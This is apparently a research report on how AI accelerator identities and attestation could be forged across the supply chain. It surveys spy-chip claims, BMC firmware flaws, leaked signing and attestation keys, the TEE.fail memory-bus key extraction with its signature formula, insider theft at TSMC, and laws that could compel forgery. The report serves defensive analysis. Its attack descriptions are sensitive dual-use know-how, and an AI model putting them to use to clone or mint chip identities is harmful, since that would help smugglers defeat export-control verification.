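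The new article gave some support to the original claim. Several technology employees described FBI briefings, and a security executive who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft recalled a US Air Force briefing about a chip built into the design of the finished board. Bloomberg also offered a reason for the official silence. It said American officials had left many of the servers alone to keep the Chinese government from realising it had been discovered and to learn what the hackers were after.

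Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's article a mishmash of old and inaccurate allegations. The company said that no government agency had ever contacted it about the supposed investigations, and that several agencies that Bloomberg said had opened them were still using its products. It also quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg had described to the agency had happened.

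Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, credited the reporters with new details about American suspicions of Supermicro but still wanted to know why no spy chip had appeared in public. Hackett quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who thought Bloomberg should not have run the follow-up on third- and fourth-hand sourcing. Bloomberg had not retracted the first article.

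### What the evidence supports

Bloomberg published testimony, most of it anonymous. It never made public a chip, altered board, laboratory report or internal document that would let an outsider check the claim. A senior engineer quoted by Gizmodo said Apple's investigators had nothing to examine either.

Engineers mostly accepted that such an attack could work. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley explained that a BMC loads some of its data from a separate memory chip over very few wires. A rogue chip with two connections could hide the real contents from the BMC and replace them with its own. A separate security chip that reads the same memory might catch this, unless the rogue chip showed it the original contents. NVIDIA's public diagrams leave out some of the wiring, so it isn't clear whether the attack would work on its trays.

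Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, also found the attack plausible but didn't believe the story. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have come out by then, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant a back door.

Schneier's argument is persuasive, and it has grown stronger because no specimen seems to have surfaced in the eight years since. Dozens of companies supposedly had one of these chips, and a chip the size of a rice grain is visible to the naked eye, unlike a change of dopant inside a transistor. American officials may have investigated something real at Supermicro, perhaps altered firmware, and the account may have changed as it passed from one person to another. But the claim that Apple and Amazon found implanted chips is probably wrong.

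The 2018 article, even if entirely true, does not describe a forged accelerator identity. The alleged chip worked through the BMC. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) lists what a single BMC login controls, including the keyboard, power, boot media and firmware updates. With that access, an intruder could take over the host and relay or block 4471's attestations, but would still have to get the key from inside the GPU to forge its identity.

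### Interception in transit

There is much better evidence that governments tamper with equipment after it leaves the factory. Edward Snowden leaked an internal NSA article from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. In it, an NSA manager describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to its targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. In one case, an implant connected back to the NSA several months later. Photographs with the article show people opening a Cisco box.

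This is the agency's own description of its work, so it doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Riley said in the NPR interview that the American government is very good at hardware attacks, and he read the Chinese foreign ministry's reply to his story as a hint at those attacks.

Someone who intercepts a server containing accelerator 4471 can do roughly what the board maker could, without help from anyone at the factory. Inspecting the factory or the boards in its warehouse would not reveal the tampering. The interceptor can also target a single customer, so checking a sample of other customers' servers would probably miss it too. A buyer could compare the certificates in the machine with the maker's shipping list, which would expose a swapped accelerator but not an added part that left 4471 and its key alone.

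### Flaws in management firmware

An attacker can take over a BMC through a flaw in its firmware, without adding a chip. NVIDIA's security researchers found three flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025 along with patches. One let someone with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware despite the signature check. The check used a table to determine which parts of the new firmware the signature covered, but the table was in the uploaded file, where an attacker could edit it.

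The security company Binarly soon found a way round the patch. It also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards that could also defeat the BMC's hardware root of trust (Ivanov 2025, *Broken Trust*). On the board that Binarly tested, the root of trust checked only the first stage of startup, so an altered operating system could still run. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists nearly a hundred products affected by this second flaw and reports no known attacks. Binarly told Ars Technica that the affected fleets include AI data centres (*Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*).

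Binarly then got around the next set of patches too. Supermicro released working patches in January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of repairs (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). On one board, however, the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder who already has full control might bypass them.

These cases are much better documented than the 2018 allegation, because Binarly published working demonstrations and Supermicro confirmed the flaws. They are evidence of mistakes rather than sabotage. A dishonest board factory wouldn't need such a flaw, because it can write altered firmware before the server ships. Someone with a leaked firmware-signing key wouldn't need one either. But the flaws let an operator or a hacker make similar changes later, without the factory's help.

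Other companies' BMCs have security flaws too. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres, and NVIDIA's team wrote nine working exploits for them. In August 2026, the security company runZero announced flaws in BMCs from Supermicro, Dell, HPE and others, and in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. Its scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed directly to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

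In a GB200 switch tray, a separate security chip measures the BMC's firmware and signs the result. A compromised BMC still delivers the report, but it can't change the measurement or substitute an old one if the verifier chose *n*. It could forward the challenge to a healthy tray, and the verifier would notice only if it knew which certificate belongs to which tray.

Measuring firmware helps less when the approved version has a flaw. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported a vulnerability rated 9.5 out of 10 in startup firmware used by most of the world's server vendors, as quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reports that an exploit is already circulating. A server with the vulnerable version can produce a valid report that matches the vendor's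 published values, because nobody has changed the firmware file. The verifier has to reject that version specifically, which would also exclude servers that haven't been hijacked until their operators install a patch.

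## What do leaked keys reveal about where provisioning fails?

There seems to be no public case of anyone forging an AI accelerator's identity. But many secret keys have leaked from makers of phones, SIM cards and computers, and those leaks give some idea of which provisioning steps fail.

A stolen firmware-signing key lets a thief run altered code on genuine devices, a stolen device key lets them clone that device, and a stolen CA key lets them mint new identities. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes most of the PC cases in the table. Several of these involve Boot Guard, Intel's check on the first firmware a PC runs.

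| Case | Kind of key | How it got out | Reach | Can the maker replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM cards, 2010 (reported 2015) | Device keys | Spies copied files on their way to phone companies | Reportedly millions of keys | Only with a new SIM |
| RSA SecurID, 2011 | Probably device secrets | Intruders in the maker's network | About 40 million users | Only with a new token |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Code-signing keys | Intruders in the company's network | Two certificates | Both had already expired |
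| LC/FC, 2022 | Boot Guard and other firmware keys | Somebody posted them on GitHub | 47 Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products | Not the Boot Guard keys |
| Android platform certificates, 2022 | App-signing keys | Unknown | Ten certificates | Yes |
| MSI, 2023 | Boot Guard and other firmware keys | A ransomware gang published them | 116 devices for the Boot Guard keys | Not the Boot Guard keys |
| PKfail, 2024 | Test key for Secure Boot | The private half was in a 2023 leak | About 10% of firmware examined | Yes, with an update |
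| Clevo, 2025 | Boot Guard keys | The firmware update package contained them | 15 Gigabyte firmware images | No |
| Android attestation keys, continuing | Device keys shared by a batch | Makers' mistakes and flaws in phones | One batch of phones per key | Yes, but the whole batch fails |

### Copies outside the device

A SIM card identifies a phone to the network with a secret key stored in its chip, and the phone company needs a copy of that key to verify the card. SIM makers such as Gemalto write the keys into the cards and send the copies to phone companies in large files. The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had automated the copying of these files in transit. Many SIM makers sent the files by email or file transfer with weak or occasionally no encryption. In one two-week trial, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by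 searching six email addresses.

Gemalto (2015) accepted that American and British spies had probably targeted it, but said they could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, and that it had never sold SIMs to the Somali company from which GCHQ reported taking 300,000 keys. Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* reports that security researchers thought Gemalto was playing down the attack.

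Both accounts put the main weakness in the transfer of the keys, not in the step that writes them into cards. GCHQ's automated method got nothing from Pakistani networks, and Gemalto says it was using its secure transfer system with those networks at the time. Gemalto also points to a GCHQ table in which only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM suppliers, so improving security only at SIM factories would have left most of the exchanges exposed.

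Accelerator 4471 avoids this risk if it makes its own key pair, but not if the factory injects a key made elsewhere.

RSA, a security company, lost secrets that it had kept in its own network. Its SecurID tokens display login codes computed from a secret seed. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* explains that each token has a different seed, which nobody can change. Intruders broke into RSA in March 2011. When the company offered replacement tokens that June, it still hadn't said exactly what the intruders took, but many security experts suspected they had taken the seeds.

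RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Executives at another defence company, L-3, said its attackers had used cloned tokens, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, but RSA confirmed only the Lockheed case. If L-3's executives were right, the thieves cloned tokens from the manufacturer's data without touching the originals.

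Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA's parent company, EMC, set aside $81.3 million to help customers after the breach, Computerworld (2011) reported. A chipmaker in RSA's position would have to replace accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A chipmaker can avoid this risk by never holding the private keys, or by destroying its copies, as Nertney says NVIDIA does.

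### Android's batch keys

Android phones are the closest comparison to AI chips, because they also sign attestations with keys installed at the factory. Google (2019) required makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later to install a "batch attestation key" that Google provided. Many phones share each key so that apps can't use it to track one person's phone.

Makers often store the key and its certificates in a file called a keybox. They normally encrypt the file for one particular phone, so a copy is useless elsewhere. But makers' development software often accepts unencrypted keyboxes too, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*. If a maker or supplier uses an unencrypted keybox in phones for sale, anyone who extracts the file can make other devices pass as phones from that batch. Google forbids using unencrypted keyboxes in phones for sale, but it can't fully automate the check and relies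 partly on audits and the makers' own statements.

Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes phone makers who leaked keys themselves, for example by publishing a firmware package that contained both a keybox and the keys to decrypt it. Other keys leaked through flaws in the phones' secure hardware.

Google can revoke a leaked key, but then every genuine phone in the batch fails the check too. People who trade in keyboxes report that Google often revokes a key within days or a couple of weeks of it spreading widely. Some users have therefore stopped sharing keys and instead forward each challenge to a phone elsewhere that holds a working key, much as the board in Oslo could forward a challenge to 4471.

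Google is also replacing factory-installed private keys. Under its new system, each phone generates its own secret, the factory reads out only a public key, and Google's servers issue short-lived certificates. Google has made the change slowly, introducing the system in Android 12 and requiring it in Android 15. Quarkslab says factory keys are phased out in Android 16. According to Bayton, older phones that can't switch will keep their factory keys under the old root certificate indefinitely.

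The new system removes the private key that a factory could leak, but Google, like accelerator makers, still depends on the factory to list public keys honestly.

### Firmware-signing keys

Firmware-signing keys are the most common type in the table. Companies published some of them by accident. Binarly's researchers found the private keys in the Clevo update package without breaking any encryption. Two were inside a program, and some files also stored them unencrypted.

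Leaks at one company can also affect another's products. Clevo's keys turned up in firmware for Gigabyte devices, and a key in the MSI leak affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

Makers can't easily repair the damage from leaked Boot Guard keys. A PC's fuses hold a hash that determines which Boot Guard key the machine trusts, and Binarly (2025) notes that nobody can change that hash. Firmware released in 2025 still used keys that had leaked years before. Caliptra has room for sixteen vendor key hashes, which should let a maker abandon a leaked key if it has set up another.

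PKfail was easier to fix. Many PC makers had shipped machines whose platform key was a test key with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. The platform key is the master key for Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the operating system. Binarly (2024) found an untrusted platform key in 791 of the 10,095 firmware images that people uploaded to a free checking tool. The devices with test keys included cash machines, medical equipment and voting machines. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, advised owners to update the firmware or replace the key.

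AMD made a similar mistake with its processors' microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. Google's researchers found that AMD's signature check used an example key from a NIST publication, which let them forge updates. A chipmaker could likewise fail to replace a test value with the real key that protects its certificate requests.

Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) describes ten certificates that attackers used to sign malware. An app signed with one of them could get the same privileges as the Android system. *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (Schneier, 2022) lists Samsung, LG and MediaTek among the affected companies. Most of the malware was ordinary adware, so Rapid7 suspected that the keys had circulated widely. The attackers couldn't use the leaked keys to send system updates, which require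 a different key.

In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and published two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other people soon used them to sign malware. Nothing public suggests that the group obtained GPU identity keys.

A thief can't compute chip 4471's identity key from a firmware-signing key. The thief could run altered firmware on 4471, but the chip's attestation should reveal the change. The danger is greater during provisioning, because OpenTitan's factory software lists the senders from which a chip will accept secrets, and someone who could sign a new version could presumably add themselves to that list.

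### The missing CA keys

Nobody in the table lost a CA key or persuaded a CA to certify a device that didn't exist. The clearest precedent for minting is from 2011, when an attacker obtained false website certificates from Comodo.

Among the hardware cases, the Android leaks come closest. Many phones share a batch key, so someone who steals one can forge identities for any number of phones that don't exist. A stolen accelerator key would cause less damage because it belongs to one chip, and a verifier could notice if the same identity appeared in two places. An AI chipmaker that adopted batch keys to protect customers' privacy would lose this advantage.

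CA keys may be absent from the leaks because companies protect them better. Makers often keep a root CA offline, whereas engineers use firmware-signing keys whenever they build a new version, and suppliers may need those keys too. A factory's provisioning CA falls between the two in exposure, because it has to sign for as long as the production line runs.

### An insider theft at TSMC

By August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors had arrested six people over the suspected theft of secrets from TSMC (Fortune, 2025). The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, was an engineer at TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. The indictment alleges that Chen repeatedly asked two other people for trade secrets from mid-2023 to the first half of 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's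 2-nanometre process.

In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and four others to up to six years, according to AP (2026). The court also fined Tokyo Electron 150 million New Taiwan dollars, or about $4.8 million. It found that Chen had wanted to do better at work, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026).

The case concerned manufacturing methods, and nobody accused Chen of taking identity keys, but it shows that insiders at the most important foundry for AI chips were willing to break its rules for a supplier. To its credit, TSMC noticed irregularities and filed the complaint itself, but by then the requests had gone on for about two years.

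Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that insiders who can photograph process secrets might also be able to alter production records. An employee could help smugglers by deleting chips from the database. Unlike photographing a screen, this would require permission to change the database or a way around its controls.

As a defence, Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a fingerprint of its list of chip IDs without publishing the list. TSMC would build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash was left. A later change to any entry would change the final hash. For a list of a million chips, TSMC could prove that 4471 was on it by revealing about 20 hashes, without disclosing the other entries.

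If TSMC published the hash soon after making the chips, an insider couldn't secretly delete 4471 later. But publishing the hash wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start, or a chip that nobody recorded. Cankaya considers secret production before publication a somewhat contrived threat. The threat is more plausible if a test house can report working dies as scrap.

### Taking keys from machines in use

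An attacker who can buy a machine and extract its key may not need help from anyone in the factory. Server processors have protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's administrator. The makers do not require these areas to withstand physical attacks, but *πCreds* (2026) calls the extraction of attestation keys practical.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such a key from an Intel server that Intel still rated as fully trusted. They placed a home-made circuit board between the processor and a memory module and recorded the data passing through. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put its cost at about $170,000.

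Intel encrypts the memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. To make a signature, the processor multiplies a point on the elliptic curve by a secret one-time number *u*. It handles *u* a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a table in memory. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of every table entry, then watched which entries the processor read, which gave them *u*. The standard signature formula then gives the private key *d*:

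*d* = (*s* × *u* − *h*) / *r*

Here *r* and *s* are the two numbers in the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime set by the curve. A single signature was enough to recover the key.

An attacker with the stolen key can certify new attestation keys and sign false reports about any machine. This resembles minting identities on a small scale, but every certificate still traces back to the server whose key was stolen, so an inspectorate that counted servers could catch the reuse.

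Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own while running their workload without protection, but they didn't extract a key from a GPU. Their circuit board wouldn't fit between an H100 and its main memory because both are inside the same package. The voltage attacks on the Tegra X2 and AMD processors suggest that other methods might work, but nobody seems to have published a way to extract the identity key of a current data-centre GPU.

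An operator that wants to clone a few of its own accelerators would probably prefer a physical attack that extracts their keys, if someone finds one, to bribing factory staff, because it already has the chips and can work on them in private. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, a related attack on older Intel servers, took less than 45 minutes with cheap equipment. At that speed, extracting 1,000 keys with one set of equipment would take about a month of continuous work.

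The factory is a more attractive target for an attacker who wants to clone many chips, or chips they never have in hand. A tester with access to unencrypted secrets can copy thousands of them without spending extra time on each chip. Extracting keys from chips doesn't help an attacker forge identities for new accelerators, because it yields only the identities of chips that already exist.

### Thefts that stay secret

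The table probably misrepresents where keys leak. It includes leaks in which a gang published the files, somebody signed malware with the key, or researchers found the key in a download. Someone who copied accelerator keys at a factory would have good reason to avoid exposing them in any of these ways, especially if a government had ordered the copying.

The SIM key thefts took place in 2010 but became public only in 2015. Gemalto noticed two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 but didn't work out who was behind them, and it linked them to the spies only after seeing the documents Snowden leaked.

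Companies often don't discover their own breaches. RSA told Congress in 2011 that it had been lucky to catch its intruders in the act, and cited a Verizon report in which outsiders had informed the victim in 86% of the breaches studied. Customers will tell a factory if its chips are unusable, but they can't see that a key has been copied.

The lack of known factory thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. If there had been ten, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would still be secret is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has the data to measure it.

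The record may also understate the future risk, because few people have had a reason to forge an accelerator's identity so far. Android attestation keys became worth stealing when apps began to refuse phones that failed attestation. Sellers now advertise working keyboxes, including "VIP" ones that supposedly last for months or years, although many have already been revoked. If governments start using chip identities to enforce export rules, smugglers would have a much stronger reason to pay for forged identities.

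## Where are these steps done, and could a host government compel forgery?

A smuggler who wants a forged identity has to bribe or trick somebody in the supply chain, but a government may be able to compel a company to forge one if the company has a factory, an office or a parent company on its territory. Most of the factories that make the leading AI accelerators of late 2026 are in Taiwan.

### Where the chips are made, packaged and tested

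NVIDIA buys its wafers from TSMC and Samsung, and its supply chain is still mainly in Asia, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. AMD and Google also have TSMC make their accelerators. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023, including processors for phones and ordinary computers. There seem to be no equally reliable figures on who packages or tests AI chips.

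TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4-nanometre-class chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, uses TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes, according to a company announcement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*. TSMC doesn't expect to make 3-nanometre chips in volume in Phoenix until the second half of 2027, so the 3-nanometre dies presumably come from Taiwan for now.

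| Step | Companies | Main location | New or planned sites elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung for some NVIDIA chips | Taiwan | Phoenix (TSMC) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor | Taiwan | Arizona (TSMC and Amkor), South Korea (Amkor) |
| Testing | KYEC, SPIL, Amkor | Taiwan | Singapore and Texas (KYEC), Arizona (Amkor) |
| Boards and servers | Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta and many others | Taiwan, with factories in many countries | Houston (Foxconn), Dallas (Wistron) |

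TSMC has packaging plants in six areas of Taiwan, from Taoyuan in the north to Tainan in the south, according to 赵's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*. SPIL also packages NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan. It belongs to ASE, the largest outsourced chip assembly and test company. Under a new agreement, SPIL will add production lines that do everything from making interposers to testing the finished package.

King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) is the company most likely to test an AI chip. It specialises in testing and does no packaging. Its main sites are in Miaoli County, Taiwan, and its customers include NVIDIA, according to TVBS's *AI Chip Testing Demand Transforms KYEC* (2026). It offers wafer sort, final test, burn-in and system-level test, so a designer could use it for every test at which the published flows write identity data.

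Board and server assembly is much more spread out. NVIDIA (2026) says the suppliers for Vera Rubin have more than 350 factories in 30 countries. NVIDIA also says 25 of its partners' factory sites are in Taiwan.

A single chip may cross borders several times. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that TSMC made some of the first GB300 GPUs in Arizona in July 2026, but that they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If 4471 were one of them, it would be made in the United States, packaged in Taiwan, and perhaps sent back to the United States for Foxconn to put in a server. Its key might be written in Arizona if NVIDIA has this done at wafer sort, but probably in Taiwan if it is done at final test. NVIDIA says that it and its partners build and test Blackwell chips in Arizona, but not which tests they do there. So even for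 an American-made GPU, the public doesn't know which government had authority over the site where it got its identity.

### New sites in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia

KYEC opened a S$100 million plant in Singapore on 22 May 2026. KYEC (2026) says the plant can do all four kinds of test and will serve makers of cars, consumer electronics and high-performance AI products. The company doesn't say which AI chips it will test there.

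In July, KYEC's board approved a much larger American plant, costing up to $1.4 billion (Wang, 2026, *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity*). The company plans to build it in Texas, and in November its general manager said the project was on schedule (Wang, 2026, *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track*).

NVIDIA is helping to pay for the plant. In October it agreed to prepay KYEC and its American subsidiary, AeternZ, for test services, and KYEC will reserve capacity for NVIDIA in return. KYEC will deduct its fees from the advance. The companies didn't disclose the amount of the advance, the size of the plant or its starting date, according to *輝達預付資金助美國擴產！* (黃, 2026).

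The deal gives NVIDIA some influence over how the plant works, which it could use to ask for audits or a separate provisioning room. It is not publicly known whether it has done so. The deal also ties NVIDIA to one test company, because NVIDIA would have to recover the rest of the advance if it left.

NVIDIA has a similar arrangement with the American company Amkor. It is paying $1.5 billion in advance for packaging and testing in Arizona, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*. A later agreement for South Korea brings the total to nearly $3 billion. TSMC has a separate ten-year agreement with Amkor in Arizona, according to Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*.

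Malaysia has a large packaging and testing industry, including plants run by ASE, Amkor and Intel. Shu (2026), in *Southeast Asia shifts from test-and-pack to multi-center advanced packaging hub*, reports from Penang that the region is moving into more advanced packaging, partly because customers want suppliers in more than one place. There seems to be no public evidence that a leading AI accelerator gets its identity in Malaysia, but that could change as the plants take on more complex chips.

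### Few sites or many?

An auditor would prefer few sites. If KYEC tests most of NVIDIA's GPUs in Miaoli County, a small team of inspectors living nearby could watch most of the machines that write the GPUs' fuses. KYEC would also have 4471's wafer-sort and final-test results in one set of records, so an inspector could compare them without asking companies in four countries for data.

The same company could also falsify both sets of results so that they matched. If an inspector found a corrupt site, the industry would struggle to do without it. TVBS calls testing capacity a bottleneck for AI chips, because the newest ones use more power and take longer to test.

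More seriously, one government has authority over TSMC, SPIL and KYEC. It might be able to force a foundry and a test house to collude even if they would never choose to. In Caliptra's flow, a government that could command both could get the checksum key from one and send false certificate requests through the other.

Building plants in other countries reduces that government's control but gives attackers more places to attack. Each new test site needs equipment that can burn fuses, and either its own HSM or a connection to one elsewhere. NVIDIA already uses a separate certificate authority (CA) for each facility that makes its switch trays. If it does the same for GPUs, every new plant adds a signing key.

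Suppose that each site has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of falling under an attacker's control. The attacker then has about a 4% chance of controlling at least one site if there are two, and about an 18% chance if there are ten. In both cases, an average of 2% of the chips pass through a site the attacker controls.

Using ten sites instead of two probably limits the damage from cloning, because an attacker who controls one site can copy the secrets of only a tenth of the chips instead of half. But it increases the risk of minting, because verifiers normally accept certificates from every site, and an attacker needs only one site's signing key to create any number of identities.

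A designer could get some of both advantages by testing chips in many places but giving them identities in only one or two. Caliptra's flow allows this, but the chips would need an extra trip, and a designer short of test capacity might not want the delay.

### What the law could demand

A government that wanted forged identities could tell a company to hand over something it already has, such as a CA's signing key or a list of injected secrets. It could also tell the company to do something new, such as sign a false certificate, add an entry to the enrollment record or change a mask.

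Laws on compelled assistance more easily cover demands for secrets a company already holds. A factory whose chips generate their own keys has no device secrets to surrender, which gives it some protection from its government as well as from thieves. A signing key is also hard to hand over if it is kept in a hardware security module (HSM) that never exports it, though the government could seize the HSM or demand signatures instead.

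No country in the table has a law written for forging chip identities. The last column is a judgement based on the laws' general terms, and no court is known to have decided the question.

| Country | Main laws | What the government can demand | Forged identities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Communication Security and Surveillance Act; All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | Help from telecoms companies with wiretaps; goods and facilities in a declared emergency | Probably not in peacetime |
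| Singapore | Criminal Procedure Code; Cybersecurity Act 2018 | Decryption keys in a criminal investigation; action against a serious and imminent cyber threat | Perhaps existing keys; forgery would stretch the wording |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998; Security Offences (Special Measures) Act 2012 | Passwords and decryption codes during a search; help with interception in security cases | Perhaps existing keys; forgery is doubtful |
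| United States | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act; All Writs Act | Secret technical help with approved surveillance; help in carrying out other court orders | Possible for a named target, but untested |
| China | National Intelligence Law of 2017 | Support for intelligence work, and silence about it | Yes, on a plain reading |

China's law has the widest wording. Its Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a duty the state can enforce in every case or a general statement of principle. Either way, a Chinese company that received a request would have little chance of getting an independent court to block it.

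The American surveillance act is narrower but still covers more than phone companies. A court order under it can require a "specified person" to provide technical assistance and protect the secrecy of the operation. An accelerator's designer might be such a person if the accelerator were part of a computer that the government had permission to watch. The government would find it much harder to use the act to compel the production of 10,000 identities for chips that don't exist, since producing them isn't surveillance of anybody.

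The text of a law is an imperfect guide to what a government can compel, because governments sometimes interpret their powers in secret. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that a secret American court had let the NSA collect the phone records of millions of people. The court relied on a law about business records "relevant" to an investigation, which few readers had expected to allow collection on that scale.

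A government can also reach a factory abroad through its parent company. KYEC signed the agreement with NVIDIA together with AeternZ, so the Texas plant will be subject to American law while its owner is subject to Taiwan's. Amkor is the reverse, an American company with plants in Asia.

### Apple, the FBI and a compelled signature

In the closest American precedent, a federal magistrate ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI open an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The order, issued under the All Writs Act of 1789, required Apple to write and sign a version of its software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode.

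The FBI couldn't write that software itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. In a court filing that March, the Justice Department suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred not to do the work. Apple fought the order. The department dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. Meanwhile, a federal judge in New York had decided in a drug case that the Act did not allow this kind of order.

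Apple argued, among other things, that the order would be a heavy burden, estimating that six to ten engineers would need two to four weeks to write the software. A chip designer could not make that argument about a false certificate, because its HSM could sign one in a fraction of a second. It could still argue, as Apple did, that the damage to its customers' trust would be far greater than the work involved.

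The Justice Department's suggestion about the signing key had a precedent. In 2013, the FBI wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. A court ordered the company to surrender the private key that protected the connections of all its roughly 400,000 customers. Its founder, Ladar Levison, gave up the key after the court imposed daily fines, then closed the service. For some time, a secrecy order prevented him from explaining why. A stolen CA key would similarly affect every chip under it, even if the government were targeting only one.

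### The British order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the government require a communications company to keep the ability to remove its own encryption, and forbids the company from disclosing the order. In January 2025 the government gave Apple such an order covering encrypted backups in its cloud service. When The Washington Post reported the order in early February, Apple could not confirm it, but two weeks later the company stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to customers in Britain.

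In April, a British tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of Apple's legal challenge secret. American officials also objected to the order, and in August the US Director of National Intelligence said Britain had agreed to withdraw it. Newspapers reported in October that Britain had issued a second order, limited to British users.

The secret order to Apple became public within weeks, and Apple could legally resist it by withdrawing the product. A chip designer could do something similar by closing the certificate authority at one site and issuing its chips' identities elsewhere. A test house that depended on that site for its income would find it harder to refuse such an order.

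### Pressure without an order

Governments often get what they want from chip companies without a law that requires it. When the United States allowed NVIDIA to sell H20 chips to certain Chinese customers in August 2025, officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue. According to NVIDIA's annual report, the government never published a regulation requiring this. The same report describes the Chinese government discouraging customers from buying NVIDIA's data-centre products.

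Taiwan has strong influence over TSMC too. Its parliament passed a law that stops TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad and requires government approval for its foreign investments, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. Officials who wanted a favour could use that approval power to pressure TSMC without making an explicit threat.

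None of these cases involved forgery, which would be much riskier for a company. A foundry or test house that forged identities for its government could lose its largest customers if they found out. A company under pressure is therefore more likely to do something deniable, such as respond slowly to an audit or hand over a copy of some production records. Those records could still help a forger choose plausible serial numbers.

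### Crypto AG and covert recruitment

A government that doesn't want to risk a refusal can act without the company's knowledge, or secretly own the company. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that sold to more than 120 countries. Without most employees knowing, the agencies arranged for many customers to get machines with weakened encryption, while some friendly governments got secure ones.

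The Germans left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and German and Swiss television published the full story in 2020, half a century after the purchase. Suspicions had been strong since the early 1990s, when Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, but many governments kept buying the machines.

A covert owner could hardly take over TSMC, one of the world's most closely watched companies. A supplier of HSMs or test-equipment software would be a closer parallel to Crypto AG, since one small company can sell to many factories. A weakened random number generator in an HSM would also be hard to notice from outside, as it was in Crypto AG's machines.

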